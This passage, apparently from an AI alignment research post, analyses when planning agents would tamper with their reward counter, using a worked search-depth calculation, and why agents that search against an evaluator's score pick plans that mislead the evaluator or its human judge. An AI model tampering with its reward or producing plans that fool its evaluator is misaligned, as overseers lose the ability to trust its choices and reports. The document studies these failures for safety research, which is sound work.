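Many planners fall between AlphaZero and AIXI. Their models might include the reward channel, but they judge plans partly or wholly by values learned from past reward. Steven Byrnes, who studies AI designs that resemble the brain, has complained that even experts "sometimes sloppily talk" as if reinforcement learning agents plan to maximise future reward. Turner quotes this with approval, but thinks many experts mean it literally.

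In a planner of this kind, past reward shapes the values that the planner uses to choose plans. A cleaning robot that has learned to value rubbish in the bin would judge a plan to seize the reward counter by how much rubbish ends up in the bin. Turner adds that an intelligent agent would foresee how the resulting reinforcement could change its values. If the robot made itself care about the counter, it would stop putting rubbish away, so by its present values it should leave the counter alone. The agent in the grid that avoids the user reasons in the same way, but here the values come from training.

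How long this protection lasts depends on how the planner combines learned values with predicted rewards. MuZero's search, for example, adds up the rewards it predicts along a path and then adds the network's value estimate for the state where the path ends. Suppose the cleaning robot plans this way, with the same rewards as before and a discount factor of 0.99. Continuing to work is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 at any search depth. The robot has never tampered with the counter, so suppose its network gives the state after tampering a value of zero. A search that looks k steps ahead then gives the tampering plan a total of

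100 × (0.99^10 − 0.99^k)

This passes 50 only when k reaches 91. A robot that looks 20 steps ahead keeps working, but with the same learned values it tampers with the counter if it looks 100 steps ahead. As in the chess program with reversed scoring, deeper search makes the robot's choices depend more on the reward and less on the learned values.

The protection disappears if the network learns that controlling the counter is worth 100. The tampering plan is then worth about 90, and a ten-step search is enough to choose it. A model-free learner would have to tamper at least once to learn the value of controlling the counter. An agent that trains on imagined experience, as Dreamer does, could learn it without touching the counter, provided its model predicts the effect of tampering correctly.

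*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* similarly guesses that a policy trained with Dreamer to find cheese in a maze would look more like a reward maximiser than the policies in earlier maze experiments. Its reason is that Dreamer's developers were trying to build a strong maximiser, while the earlier researchers only needed policies to study. Turner replied that selection by human researchers was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward, but he was interested in a bet on Dreamer. The calculation above gives a more direct reason to test the guess. The maze would need a reward channel the agent could tamper with, so that the test could show whether the agent pursued reward or cheese.

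### Plans that fool the evaluator

If learned values can restrain a planner, designers might try to build that restraint in by having one part of the system propose plans and another part, perhaps a model of a careful human judge, score them. The system would then carry out the highest-scoring plan. Turner argued against this design in two posts from November 2022, *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* and *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*.

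The objection is that such an agent aims at a high score from the evaluator. A plan that misleads the evaluator can score as well as a good plan, and often scores better. As with best-of-n selection, comparing more plans makes the agent more likely to choose one of these rare misleading plans. A better evaluator makes them rarer, but a more capable planner examines more plans or learns where to look for the misleading ones.

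Turner doubts that reinforcement learning makes reward a trained policy's goal, but accepts that an explicit search for plans that score highly on a criterion optimises that criterion. Turner therefore advises against building the search around an evaluator's score, and would rather train an agent that values the outcome itself and uses its values to think of plans as well as to rank them. For example, someone who values honest work doesn't look for the argument that would make fraud seem most honest, and has a reason not to.

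These designs are harder to keep separate than the advice suggests. An agent that values honest work still has to compare plans, and it can judge them wrongly. When Hallak and colleagues let Atari agents search using their own learned value estimates, with no separate judge, the search favoured actions that the agents had overrated, and they often played worse than without search. An agent with good values is safer only if it considers few plans, mostly generates sensible ones, or treats a surprisingly high score as a possible mistake.

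Gwern thinks critics of planning make too much of such errors, because many tasks leave nothing to push to an extreme. An animal in a T-shaped maze can only turn left or right, and an overestimate may even help by prompting it to explore. Two options do leave little room for a plan that fools the evaluator. But an agent that can write any text or run any program has far more options, and some of its plans may include messages to the person who judges them.
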